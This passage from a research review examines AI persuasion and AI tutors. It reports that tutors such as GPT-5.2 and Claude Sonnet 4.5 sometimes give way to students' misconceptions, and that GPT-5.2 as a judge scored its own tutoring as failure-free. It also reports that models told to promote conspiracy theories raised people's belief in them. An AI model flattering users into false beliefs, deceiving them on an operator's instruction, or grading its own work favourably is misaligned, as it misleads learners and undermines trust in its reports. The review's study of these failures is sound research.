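Most of the influence faded. Among people the researchers reached again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. One conversation may therefore influence people much less than regularly consulting the same system.

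### AI tutors as misleading teachers

Students consult the same system repeatedly, and they have trouble noticing its mistakes because they are still learning the subject. An AI tutor can mislead them by agreeing with a false belief they already hold. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, tested how often this happens with GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A simulated student stated a misconception, read the tutor's reply and then pressed the tutor, in one of three ways, to agree.

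| How the student pressed | GPT-5.2 gave way | Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Used advanced jargon from another context | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| Said that notes or a teacher supported the claim | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Asked the tutor not to say it was wrong | 18.1% | 8.9% |

Each model gave way in about 14% of cases overall, but that figure depends heavily on who was judging. GPT-5.2, one of two automated judges, recorded no failures in its own tutoring, while Claude recorded that GPT-5.2 had failed in 14.1% of cases. Kasneci and Kasneci reviewed the 530 cases, from both tutors, on which the judges disagreed, and classed 520 as failures.

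They also checked a sample of 98 replies that both judges had passed, and decided that 10 were failures. If the same share of all the agreed passes were failures, the overall failure rate would be about 23%, though a sample this small leaves a wide margin of error. It is also unclear how much the pressure contributed, because the judges scored only the tutor's second reply, and some tutors may have accepted the misconception from the start.

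*SafeTutors* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on mathematics, physics and chemistry. One category of failure covers misleading explanations, invented facts and one-sided claims. On single questions designed to provoke these failures, the models failed about 61% of the time on average. In longer conversations the rate fell to about 12%, which Hazra and colleagues attribute to the extra context.

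GPT-5-mini did far better than the average, failing on 4–12% of the single questions, depending on the subject. The other ten models date from 2023 and 2024, so the average is weak evidence about current tutors. The test questions also differ from ordinary homework, because Hazra and colleagues wrote them to elicit bad teaching and used another model to discard those that didn't seem risky enough.

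Most of the "harm" in their benchmark doesn't involve deception. For example, if a student solving $3x+5=20$ asks whether $x=2$, the benchmark counts it as unsafe for the tutor to answer "No, $x=5$" and show the working, because the student no longer has to think. That may well be poor teaching, but the answer doesn't teach the student anything false.

Neither benchmark measured whether a student learned something false. The students were simulated, and Hazra and colleagues used another model's assessment of the conversation to estimate how much the students had learned. Kasneci and Kasneci say that they have not shown lasting misconceptions or reduced learning.

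A failure rate also can't show whether students would be better off without the tutor. Suppose 100 students hold a misconception and press a tutor to agree. The tutor agrees with 14 and corrects the other 86, half of whom change their minds. Then 57 students still hold the misconception, which is fewer than the original 100 but more than the 50 who would hold it if the tutor corrected everyone. The 14 it agreed with may also be more confident in the misconception than before. Hazra and colleagues cite randomised trials in which AI tutoring matched or beat active classroom methods on short-term learning, so a tutor that sometimes misleads can still help on average. Delikoura and colleagues list over-reliance and weaker independent learning skills among the reported problems, and a short-term test could miss both.

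### Remedies and what they do to good advice

The simplest remedy for unintentional mistakes is to have the model state its uncertainty. Steyvers and colleagues asked models to begin their explanations with "I am sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", then analysed only the responses whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. People's ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones better with these responses than with ordinary explanations. A general loss of trust would not produce this improvement.

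But matched wording didn't make people more accurate on the multiple-choice questions, where they also gave their own answers. If a model is 40% sure of its answer to a question with four options, the other three have an average chance of 20% each. A user who knows nothing about the subject should still choose the model's answer, even if they doubt it. When participants chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Doubt is more useful to someone who can look the answer up or ask an expert.

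People also believed an answer more when it was worded with certainty. This makes the remedy useless against a manipulative system, which can word any answer that way.

For such a system, Costello and colleagues tried telling GPT-4o to persuade people using only accurate claims. When it argued for a conspiracy theory, it then raised belief by 4.6 points instead of 11.9. Its effect when arguing against one hardly changed, at 11.0 points compared with 12.9. Part of the benefit came from the 15% of conversations in which the model was told to promote the theory but didn't. Without any such instruction, GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory it was supposed to promote, and lowered belief in it by 14 points. These safeguards depend on whoever controls the model, so they can't protect a user from an operator who wants to mislead.

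After the first model had promoted a conspiracy theory, participants learned that it had deceived them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving people more sceptical than when they started. In the fourth, Costello and colleagues found that corrections also preserved the drop in belief when the first model had argued against the theory. However, the corrections came immediately, and people outside experiments are rarely told that they have just been deceived.

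The second source in the GPT-4o experiments was the same kind of model with different instructions. It can recognise false claims that the first model was told to make, but it would be less likely to catch unintended errors, because both models might make them.

Warnings seem less effective. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive. Even a warning that lowered trust might not help people, because in Costello and colleagues' experiments, those who trusted AI less also learned less from it when it was right.

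Delaying advice could give people time to think for themselves. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that some designs, such as making people decide before they saw an AI's suggestion, reduced overreliance compared with showing an explanation. People tended to like the most effective designs least. Deciding first is not enough, though. In Danry and colleagues' study, all participants rated each headline before they saw the AI's verdict, and wrong verdicts still changed their minds.

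In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, slowing and shortening an AI's messages made the AI about 4 points less persuasive. They did not test whether this reduced the effect of false claims more than that of true ones. An honest adviser limited to 12 claims instead of 37 would probably lose influence too.
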